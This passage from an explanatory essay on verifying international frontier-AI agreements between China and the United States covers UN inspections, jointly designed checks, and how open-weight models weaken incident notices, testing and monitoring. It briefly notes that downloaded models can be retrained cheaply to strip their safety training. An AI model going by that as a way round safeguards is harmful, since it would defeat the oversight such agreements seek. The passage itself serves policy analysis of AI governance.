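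After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to admit weapons inspectors, using the enforcement power that the UN Charter exempts from its rule against intervening in domestic affairs. The council could impose AI inspections in the same way on countries with little frontier AI. But China and the United States, which have the most, can each veto such a resolution, so inspecting either one would require its consent.

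States may consent more readily to checks that their own specialists helped design. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western authors call for research on verification that both countries can trust. Daley cites as a precedent the scientists who tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments had agreed on a treaty, but their work took two decades.

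### What open-weight models do to each level

A false report about an open-weight model is easy to expose because anyone can download the model and run the agreed test. A foreign government needs no permission or inspector, as NIST's evaluations of Chinese models showed. But the result comes too late to prevent the release. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a violation only after people have copied the model.

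Incident notices become less reliable when copies of a model are downloaded, because the developer has no record of what those copies do. An agreement could define the state of origin as the state where the computer running the copy is located. That state would have to give notice of an incident, and the state where the developer is based would also receive the notice.

Passing a test also means less for a model that can be downloaded, because a user can retrain it with far less computing power than its original training took, and so remove whatever made it safe. Common testing methods would have to include attempts to do this, and joint testers would have to carry them out before the model's release. Even then, a pass would cover only the alterations that the testers had thought of.

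Cluster monitoring can still detect the original training of a large open model. It is little use afterwards, since people can run or modify many such models on equipment too small for a satellite to find. Similarly, inspectors can visit the developer's data centre, but not every office and laboratory that holds a copy.

Checks on open models therefore matter most before the developer publishes the weights. A company that discovers a fault in a closed model can switch off public access, so other states could accept a weaker check at first and correct mistakes later. An agreement could require joint tests before the most capable models become open, while accepting each state's own tests for closed ones. The same rule would apply to every state, but it would bring foreign testers into China's leading laboratories far more often than into America's, and Beijing could reasonably complain.
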